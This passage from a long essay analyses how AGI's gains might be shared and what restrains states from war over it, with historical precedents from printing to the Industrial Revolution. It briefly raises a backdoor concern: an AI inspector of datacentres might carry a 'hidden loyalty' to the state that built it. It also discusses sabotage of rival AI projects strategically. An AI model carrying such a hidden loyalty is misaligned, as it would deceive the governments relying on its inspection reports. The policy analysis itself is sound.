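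Stakes aren't completely safe, though. Governments can seize them, as Argentina's did when it took over its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008. Owners can also sell them too cheaply. In the early 1990s, Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs for very little to buyers who went on to control much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their wealth in an emergency.

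Two other weaknesses of capital accounts are that they grow slowly and that somebody has to choose what goes into them. At a return of 4%, an adult would need $562,500 to receive $22,500 a year. Giving that much capital to every American adult today would take $150 trillion, which is most of American households' wealth. Under a 2025 law, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that $1,000 grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18 and would pay roughly $100 a year.

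The accounts would pay far more if AI sharply raised share prices, but only if they held shares in the companies that gained. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and some unknown robotics company took over. A fund that owned a little of every company would remove most of this risk, but small investors usually can't buy shares in private companies.

A wealth fund could buy shares in private companies, but it would concentrate power if a bad government ran it. Like state-controlled oil, it could weaken democracy, because a president who controlled both the army and the largest shareholding in AI would be hard to vote out. A government that owned shares in AI companies would also lose money whenever it restrained them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want such a fund partly as insurance against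 regulation and Chinese competition.

Governments could combine these approaches. Trammell points out that a government can choose how to raise money separately from how to distribute it, so it could tax consumption broadly, buy shares in many companies and distribute them. A negative income tax could support people in the meantime, since it works from the day it becomes law. People would need to own their shares before labour loses most of its value, because afterwards they would have less power to demand them.

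*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies can't settle how the gains are shared by volunteering to share them. The people affected have usually had to force such arrangements on the powerful, and the public hasn't yet decided what it wants. This is a good reason to distrust a scheme that an AI company designs for itself, but it doesn't show that a legislature should refuse money the company offers.

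### Countries without AI companies

A poor country could lose income to AI and be unable to tax those who gain, because they are abroad. Foreign companies pay the Philippines about $38 billion a year for call centres and other office work, roughly 8% of its output. Suppose an American bank replaces a $10 million contract in Manila with $2 million of AI from California. The bank saves $8 million and the AI company gains $2 million of sales. The Philippines loses $10 million of exports, the wages and taxes that came from them, and some of the dollars it uses to import fuel and medicine. The United States could tax part of the bank's saving, but Filipinos have no vote on how that money is spent.

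Poorer countries could then lose factory work too. South Korea and China grew rich partly by selling goods made with cheap labour, which would give a country no advantage if factories used robots that cost the same everywhere. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could undo much of what developing countries had gained from world trade. *The Next Great Divergence*, published by the UN Development Programme in December 2025, similarly warned that AI could end a long period in which poorer countries were catching up. Countries that export copper or lithium might do better, since minerals would stay scarce, but they would face the political dangers that oil states face.

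Cheap AI would also bring these countries large benefits. A village clinic with no doctor has more to gain from an AI that diagnoses illness than a hospital in Boston does. Suppose the Philippines lost all its outsourcing, which is 8% of its output, and the workers found jobs that produced half as much. Output would fall by 4%, and AI could make up for that by making the rest of the economy only 4.3% more productive, which is well within reach. But the gains would go mostly to people other than the displaced workers, and better-run clinics would not replace the dollars that outsourcing had earned from abroad.

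The average Filipino could be better off in the early years, even if many office workers weren't. The outlook is worse if AGI and robots can do all work, because the Philippines would then have little to sell except land, minerals and human company.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes three ways to share the gains with such countries: giving them resources such as computing power, widening their access to AI systems, and sending them money. Wider access is the most likely, because the seller gains too. GovAI notes that Trump administration officials favour spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, also expect rivalry between the United States and China to shape which countries benefit. A government that depended on an American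 service could lose it in a diplomatic quarrel. Downloaded models are safer because no foreign company can switch them off, but running them for a whole country takes chips and electricity. Sharing chips would help, although GovAI warns that some kinds of sharing raise security concerns.

Poor countries could try to raise the money themselves. A token tax would suit them, because a country can tax the AI services its people buy even if it has no AI companies. But rich countries may not allow it. Canada planned a tax on the revenue of large digital companies and dropped it in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada has far more bargaining power than Ghana. Poor countries could also buy shares in AI companies, but they have little money to invest. If a government invested $100 per citizen and the shares rose fivefold, a 4% annual return on their new value would pay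 each citizen $20 a year.

The remaining option is transfers from abroad. If rich countries' output grew fivefold and they gave 0.7% of it, the UN's long-standing target for aid, each of the 3.8 billion people in poorer countries could receive about $600 a year. Donors now give at most about half that percentage, and several have been cutting aid. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to share any extreme profits. Companies give up little by signing while such profits are hypothetical, but courts would later have to enforce the promise against some of the richest companies in history.

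Delivering money to people in poor countries is easier than getting rich countries to provide it. In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has been paying thousands of adults a basic income by mobile phone, in some villages for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found after about two years that people worked no less than before, and that many had moved from wage labour to running small businesses. In November 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance. The United States tested nuclear weapons there and still has a missile range on one of the atolls, which gives the Marshall Islands a claim on a rich country that most poor countries lack.

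## What holds states back from war over AGI

A war over AGI is less likely than simple bargaining models suggest, because governments have other reasons to hold back. Nuclear weapons would make such a war ruinous. A worried state could sabotage or steal its rival's AI without invading. And if AI makes every country richer, there may be less worth fighting for. But each of these restraints has a weakness, and strengthening one can weaken another.

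### Nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose theory explains why sensible governments go to war, is fairly calm about AGI. In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, he argues that AGI could end the protection nuclear weapons give only if its owner could destroy all of a rival's weapons in a surprise attack or build a defence that stopped nearly all of them. He thinks both are unlikely.

Even if AGI made a country ten times richer, it couldn't safely march on a nuclear-armed rival's capital. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can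 win even if it is poorer.

A surprise attack would have to destroy submarines, missiles on lorries, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker then destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, the chance of destroying them all is 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

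Launchers might not fail independently, because an attacker who broke into the command system could disable many at once. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and using printed tables of random codes. He adds that hacking would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

States could make the attacker's task harder in other ways. They could build decoys, or choose their moves by tossing a coin, which no intelligence could predict. If AI let attackers find submarines anywhere in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could keep some in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, beyond the reach of enemy ships. Against a near-perfect missile defence, they could use missiles that change course at random, underwater drones, or bombs smuggled in by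 the same routes as drugs.

All this takes time, which is the best objection to Fearon. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then build the sensors and missiles for a disarming strike quickly and cheaply, while a weaker rival struggled to build countermeasures. Fearon accepts that delays could matter in conventional war. But the leading state would also need time to build thousands of machines, probably in view of foreign satellites, and decoys are cheaper than the weapons meant to find them.

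Deterrence will therefore probably survive, though perhaps in a more dangerous form. A bomb hidden near a foreign port could go off by accident, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch can't be called back. States with nuclear weapons could also still fight over places that matter less to one side than its own survival. Fearon lists Taiwan among the issues that could still lead to nuclear war.

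Nor does the fear of nuclear retaliation give a state much reason to stop building AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if it expects to gain more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is what the state loses by trying. If π is 0.9, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the state needs to gain at least 122. If *D* is 10,000, it needs to gain at least 1,122, so a state has less reason to strike when retaliation would do more damage. In the paper's model of an AGI race, *D* drops out of the formula. A state that waits is just as exposed to a disaster caused by its rival's AI, so fear of disaster doesn't slow it down.

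In the model, whoever gets AGI first dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate. If Fearon is right, the loser can retaliate, so the prize is smaller than in the model. But his argument doesn't resolve the danger of an accident in someone else's laboratory, because nuclear weapons can't protect a country from that.

### Threats against a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from racing to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a state close to superintelligence to face sabotage from rivals that see it as a threat to their survival. The rivals might start by secretly spoiling its training runs and end by bombing its datacentres. If every state knows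 this, none should try for sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) admitted that the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | To hit back after an attack | To sabotage a project before it succeeds |
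| What would set it off | A nuclear attack, which nobody could miss | Research inside a datacentre |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Datacentres |
| Must the victim know who did it? | Yes, or the threat is empty | No, because the project fails either way |

Sabotage is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest datacentres give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But China and the United States, unlike the Emirates and Bahrain, have nuclear weapons.

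Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that either power could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The RAND critics also think the threat might not deter anyone, because a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it destroyed.

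A numerical example illustrates their second point. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and its rivals would wreck the project nine times out of ten. Giving up is worth nothing, and carrying on is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if it would lose more than about 11 on top of the project itself, since 0.9 × 11 is roughly 10. Wasted investment and the danger of a wider war could easily exceed that. But a state that put a very high value on superintelligence, or expected its defences to hold, would keep going.

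Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A state that has to protect its datacentres has less to spend on research, and one that ignores several milder warnings makes its intentions clear. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is a much weaker claim than their comparison with mutual assured destruction suggests.

They also need a line that rivals can see. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research needed to build its successor. They say the line needn't be exact, since no enemy has tested how large a cyberattack on America's power grid would provoke a nuclear response. But AI research is passing from people to machines gradually, which is harder to see than a blackout. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, couldn't determine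 how much of the company's speed-up came from AI, and a foreign spy would probably know less and have to decide faster.

If the line is hard to see, each side may attack too early. Mazarr and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without their proposal. They are right that governments would think of sabotage anyway. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China from building AGI. But announcing a policy of sabotage would make it harder for a government to back down once a rival seemed to have crossed the line.

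### When an attack becomes likelier

Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war over AGI unlikely. They looked at four things that would affect a government's decision: how much power is about to shift, whether an attack would prevent the shift, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. An attack makes sense only if all four favour it. For example, a government might be sure that AGI will change everything but still see that bombing a few datacentres would delay its rival by only a year.

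Rendall and colleagues add that most leaders have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as computing. But this protection weakens with every impressive new model. They also note that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

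The four conditions aren't independent, either. A leader who believes that AGI will put the country at a rival's mercy forever will accept greater losses to stop it and will probably also see conflict as inevitable, so one belief can settle most of the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a mild version of this in RAND exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures.

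A country can make its AI a less tempting target by spreading it across many well-protected sites. Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash's advice to build "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience over winning the race or slowing it.

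Protecting datacentres conflicts with MAIM, which works only while they stay exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could take heavy protection as a sign that a state is about to make its bid. Hidden datacentres are also harder to inspect. Even so, protection looks like the better choice between nuclear powers, because a state that can survive sabotage doesn't have to respond to every alarming rumour. It would be safer still if governments announced the building work in advance and did it slowly.

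### Leads that do not last

A government has little reason to start a war over an advantage that will disappear by itself. Raschka estimated in December that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Cybersecurity matters more to an army than most of what general benchmarks test, so the longer figure is probably more relevant.

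States can also steal AI models they can't download. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND volume that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a determined foreign government. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the idea that the race has to be winner-takes-all. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first.

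The theft of AI models may help keep the peace, even though it harms the companies that built them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Better security at American laboratories would keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would also remove theft as an alternative to war.

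A three-month gap could matter much more if progress sped up. If AI's ability doubled every year, a country three months behind would have AI about 84% as capable as the leader's. If it doubled every month, that country's AI would be only an eighth as capable. Unreleased models also make the real gap wider than the gap between public models. A country that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it, just as it would if it had downloaded one.

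Sytsma warns governments against panicking over a lead that will fade and against ignoring one that profits and data will make permanent. The evidence so far suggests that a lead would fade, but it comes from years in which people still did most of the research, so it would be least reliable in an intelligence explosion.

Government policy is now making leads in AI last longer. The United States restricts chip exports, and on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. That exemption may do more to prevent war than China's commerce ministry intended, because it preserves the easiest way for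 other countries to catch up.

### Plenty and better information

Some optimists think AGI would remove much of the reason for war. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Eric Drexler, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, for the idea that scarcity could largely disappear as a source of conflict. With plenty to share, a state can become very rich without taking anything from its neighbours.

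If AI creates much more wealth to share, states may need better odds of winning before they prefer war. Suppose two states can split 100 units of wealth evenly or fight, with the winner taking all 100 and the loser left with 5. Suppose also that each doubling of wealth is worth as much to a state as the last one. An even split is 3.3 doublings above 5 and winning is 4.3, so a state would need a 77% chance of winning before it preferred to fight. If AI makes the total a hundred times larger and the loser still gets 5, an even split is about 10 doublings above 5 and winning is about 11, so the state would need a 91% chance.

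This works for wealth because people value a second mansion less than the first. It works badly for rank, since two countries can't both be the strongest, however rich they are. It also works badly for security, because a state with fifty times as many factories as it has today is no safer if its rival has five hundred times as many.

Growth could even make war more tempting. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state whose chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 gained 10 units by fighting at once. If there were ten times as much to divide in each period and war cost the same, it would gain 280. If the cost of war also rose tenfold, it would gain 100, the same share of the total as before. Abundance therefore helps prevent war mainly when leaders want their people to live well, and much less when they want to be stronger than another state.

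Better information may be a more dependable benefit. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the RAND volume, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, it could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise. If both governments used similar forecasts, they might misread each other less often. She therefore thinks moving to AGI quickly and openly could be safer than moving slowly in secret.

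Her conclusion depends heavily on the word "openly". She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing in use, but admits that a state revealing its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. She also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would have left more time to agree on what to reveal. Separately, Fearon doubts the forecasts because nobody can check a prediction about a nuclear crisis against hundreds of earlier crises, so leaders couldn't easily tell whether an AI's advice was better than a general's.

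AI might also help states check that others are keeping an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND volume, write that such checks are very difficult now because the same AI can run a warehouse or an army's supply lines, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance with special hardware or watermarks.

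Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI-assisted inspections of datacentres. In principle, an AI inspector could examine everything inside, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then be erased. That would get around Vaynman and Volpe's problem, because a state could prove it was following the rules without giving away its secrets. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and neither China nor America would accept a model made by the other, since it might have a hidden loyalty. They would probably have to build and test one together, which takes more cooperation than they have now.

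### Diplomacy in 2026

The most promising step came in May, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists. This is a sensible place to begin, because neither government wants terrorists to have an AI that can design a virus, but it doesn't address what each government fears the other will do.

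At the summit, the leaders also avoided the hardest subject, chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed this partly to China making more of its own chips and being less anxious for relief. The two sides may also want different things from the talks. In their earlier AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat AI as another way to steady the overall relationship, as it had treated climate change, while the Americans sent officials who worked on security and critical technology. Regular meetings could still be valuable in a crisis, when each side would need to know quickly whether a training run had failed because of sabotage or a fault.

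Agreements among other countries leave out the states most likely to fight. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN can't force the United States or China to accept one.

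On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring AI by its perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

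A limit of this kind could give MAIM the visible line it lacks, since a number is much easier to argue about than "full automation". But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay within the limit and still improve their models by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures anyway and offered to work with OpenAI. The limit could reassure Beijing only if Chinese inspectors were able to check the score and Chinese laboratories accepted the same limit.

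## What earlier upheavals did to living standards and peace

Nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, so people look to earlier upheavals for precedents. Optimists cite the Renaissance and the wealth that followed the Industrial Revolution, while pessimists cite the wars of religion, the misery of the early factory towns and the two world wars. Upheavals on this scale have usually brought both flourishing and conflict, but much of the flourishing came decades later and went to people other than those the upheavals had hurt.

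### Great art in a bad century

The historian Ada Palmer argues in *Inventing the Renaissance* (2025) that the Renaissance was "a darker, grimmer age" than the Middle Ages for the people who lived through it. Palmer cites a 1506 letter in which a friend urged Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political thinker, to continue his history of the previous decade. Without it, the friend wrote, later generations would never believe how bad those years had been, or forgive the people who had lost so much so quickly.

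Judged by income, life expectancy, political rights and deaths in war, Renaissance Italy looks much more like severe conflict than like the future Hassabis hopes for. France invaded in 1494, and foreign armies fought there on and off until 1559. Syphilis broke out among soldiers at Naples in 1495 and spread across Europe, while plague kept coming back. Florence lost its republic for good in the 1530s. Labourers' real wages fell across most of Europe during the sixteenth century, because the population was recovering from the Black Death and more people were competing for the same land.

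In *Black Death, COVID, and Why We Keep Telling the Myth*, the Ex Urbe essay that grew into the book, Palmer writes that she loves the Renaissance because it was terrible and still achieved so much. She describes a letter in which a woman reports a burning city, approaching armies and a friend dead of plague, then compares Plato's advice on patience with Seneca's. Great art and thought are therefore a poor guide to how well most people live. Historians may one day admire the mathematics of the 2030s too, regardless of what happened to ordinary incomes.

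In *Age of Discovery* (2016), the economist Ian Goldin and the political scientist Chris Kutarna compared the printing press with the internet, and the voyages of Columbus and Vasco da Gama with globalisation. They expected that the connections that bring clever people together would also spread disease, financial trouble and extremism. One of their warnings was Girolamo Savonarola, the friar whose followers burned books, paintings and mirrors in Florence in 1497. This is a fairer use of the Renaissance than treating it as a golden age, but we can't judge from resemblances how likely these harms are to recur.

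### Printing and the Reformation

Economists can study the effects of printing because they know which cities had a press. Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and book prices fell by two-thirds over the next 50 years. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than similar cities without one. He credits printed textbooks that taught young merchants to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. Being close to a press mattered because books were expensive to move. Carrying 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

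City growth doesn't necessarily mean that living standards improved. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, perhaps from a city without a press. Dittmar notes that economists have found no effect of printing on income per person across whole economies. Some people did gain, however. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (2019), a preliminary draft by Dittmar, reports that professors' pay rose relative to skilled wages after printing spread, and that science professors gained most.

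Printing also helped Martin Luther, who published his complaints against the Catholic Church in 1517. By 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers' pamphlets usually had about eight pages, so they were cheap and easy to hide, and literate people could read them aloud to those who couldn't read. Competition between printers made them even cheaper. *New media and competition* (2019), by Dittmar and Seabold, studies the effects of competition using printers' deaths, which changed the number of competitors in a city by chance. One extra printer cut a city's book prices by 25% within a decade, according to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019).

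Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. Simply comparing cities with and without presses is misleading because printers chose where to work. Many went to towns with bishops and universities, where the Church was a big customer, and those towns were slow to become Protestant.

Rubin used geography to get around this problem. Gutenberg's assistants and partners kept the method of casting metal type largely to themselves and spread outwards from Mainz, so cities closer to Mainz were more likely to get a press early. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, Rubin could use that distance to estimate the press's effect. He also allowed for other influences, including a city's size and its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and Huldrych Zwingli led the revolt.

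| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant, from comparing similar cities | Extra chance, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The two methods give such different answers that the size of the effect is doubtful. Rubin thinks the direct comparison gives too low a figure because the Church attracted printers. But the other estimate would be wrong if places near Mainz were unusual in some way he didn't measure. He found that distance from Mainz didn't predict which cities had bishops or how fast cities had been growing, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the version he published in 2014, Rubin puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more. The historians Andrew Pettegree and Matthew Hall caution in *The reformation and the book* that the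 close link between print and Protestantism in Germany may not hold for the rest of Europe.

None of these figures measures war. Printing probably helped to divide western Christianity into the Catholic and Protestant sides that later fought each other. But civil war between them didn't begin in France until 1562, and the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands, began in 1618. By then the effect of early presses was fading in Rubin's data, and politics mattered more. Catholic France fought on the Protestant side to weaken its Habsburg rivals. Religious war had also broken out before Gutenberg printed anything, when followers of the Czech reformer Jan Hus began fighting in Bohemia in 1419. Printing therefore explains the Reformation's rapid spread much better than it explains why rulers went to war a century later.

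### Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is a closer precedent for AGI because machines took over people's work. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found Engels roughly right about the decades before he wrote. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

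Allen explains both periods with one model:

1. New technology made machines and factories more profitable. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth.
2. Profits took a growing share of national income, rising from 20% to over 40%, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half.
3. Owners did most of the saving in this model, and they invested their profits in more capital.
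4. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to go with the new technology. Wages then grew as fast as output, and by 1900 labour's share was back where it had started.

In this account, inequality enabled the investment that later raised wages. But someone who started work in 1800 saw no wage growth over the next 30 years.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this using newer data. He finds that labour's share hardly changed, at 61% in 1770, 59% in 1840 and 60% in 1860. The share going to profits rose, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

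Part of the disagreement is about prices. British factories were making cloth much more cheaply, so a week's wages bought a lot more cloth but only a little more bread, and workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Crafts calculates labour's share with the prices of what Britain produced, which is the right way to see how income was divided. But workers' standard of living depended on the prices of what they bought, and with those prices he also finds that wages lagged behind output.

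| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Output per worker | Real wages, at the prices workers paid |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts | 38% | 21% |
| Estimate based on workers hired by the year | | 35% |
| The economic historian Gregory Clark | | 46.5% |

Neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's wage figures convincing, and Crafts doesn't prefer the 35% estimate either. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the American think tank ITIF, calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best. That is right, but even the highest estimate is modest. Over a 40-year working life, wages would have grown by about 8% at Allen's rate and 29% at Clark's.

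Wages might have been lower without the machines. Britain's population was growing more than twice as fast as its old economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts estimates that under the conditions of earlier centuries, the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820, but real wages rose by 12%.

Wages are also an incomplete measure of living standards. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution*, doubts that wage data are the right place to look for lessons. She quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who pointed out that some of the bitterest disputes were over other issues, such as health, working hours, child labour and independence. In the early 1840s, life expectancy at birth was about 40 years in England as a whole but only about 25 in Manchester. Factory towns paid more than villages, but moving there for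 the money harmed many people's health.

Averages also hide the people who lost most. Handloom weavers did well at first, because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, so a weaver in 1805 had good reason to think machines were good for weavers. Power looms then began to replace them, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

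### The Swing riots

Weavers became poorer over a generation, but farm labourers could lose much of their income as soon as a threshing machine arrived. Beating grain out of its husks by hand supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest across 45 counties. People named the riots after Captain Swing, an imaginary leader whose name was signed on threatening letters. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

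Labourers had grievances besides the machines. The harvest had been poor, and landowners had fenced off common land where labourers used to keep animals. There was also news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To try to isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, matched mentions of threshing machines in newspaper advertisements and farm surveys with riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those where machines had spread.

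That comparison doesn't prove that the machines caused the unrest. Farmers might have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or bought them in places that were restless for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, for a reason unrelated to the labourers' mood. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32. In earlier decades heavy soil had made no clear difference to unrest, nor was it linked to poor relief or to the share of people working in agriculture. The machines therefore probably caused the difference in riots.

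By this method, each extra machine on record led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the direct comparison. The larger estimate is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably so high partly because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If each machine on record stands for about nine real ones, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

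The riots also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, probably because people could leave and find other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

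Caprettini and Voth say the violence ushered in a period of institutional reform, and Parliament extended the vote to more of the middle class in 1832. Their 2017 draft, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that areas with riots adopted less new technology and took out fewer patents for decades afterwards. This finding is weaker evidence because the published article leaves it out, but it suggests that conflict over a technology can delay its benefits.

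### Industrial leads and the world wars

Britain's industrial lead didn't cause a general war between the great powers. The major European states fought each other several times after 1815, but no war spread to the whole continent until 1914. These states used their new weapons mostly against much weaker opponents. In the Opium War of 1839–42, British steamships helped defeat China, which had to give up Hong Kong. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. This precedent is most worrying for countries that have neither advanced AI nor nuclear weapons.

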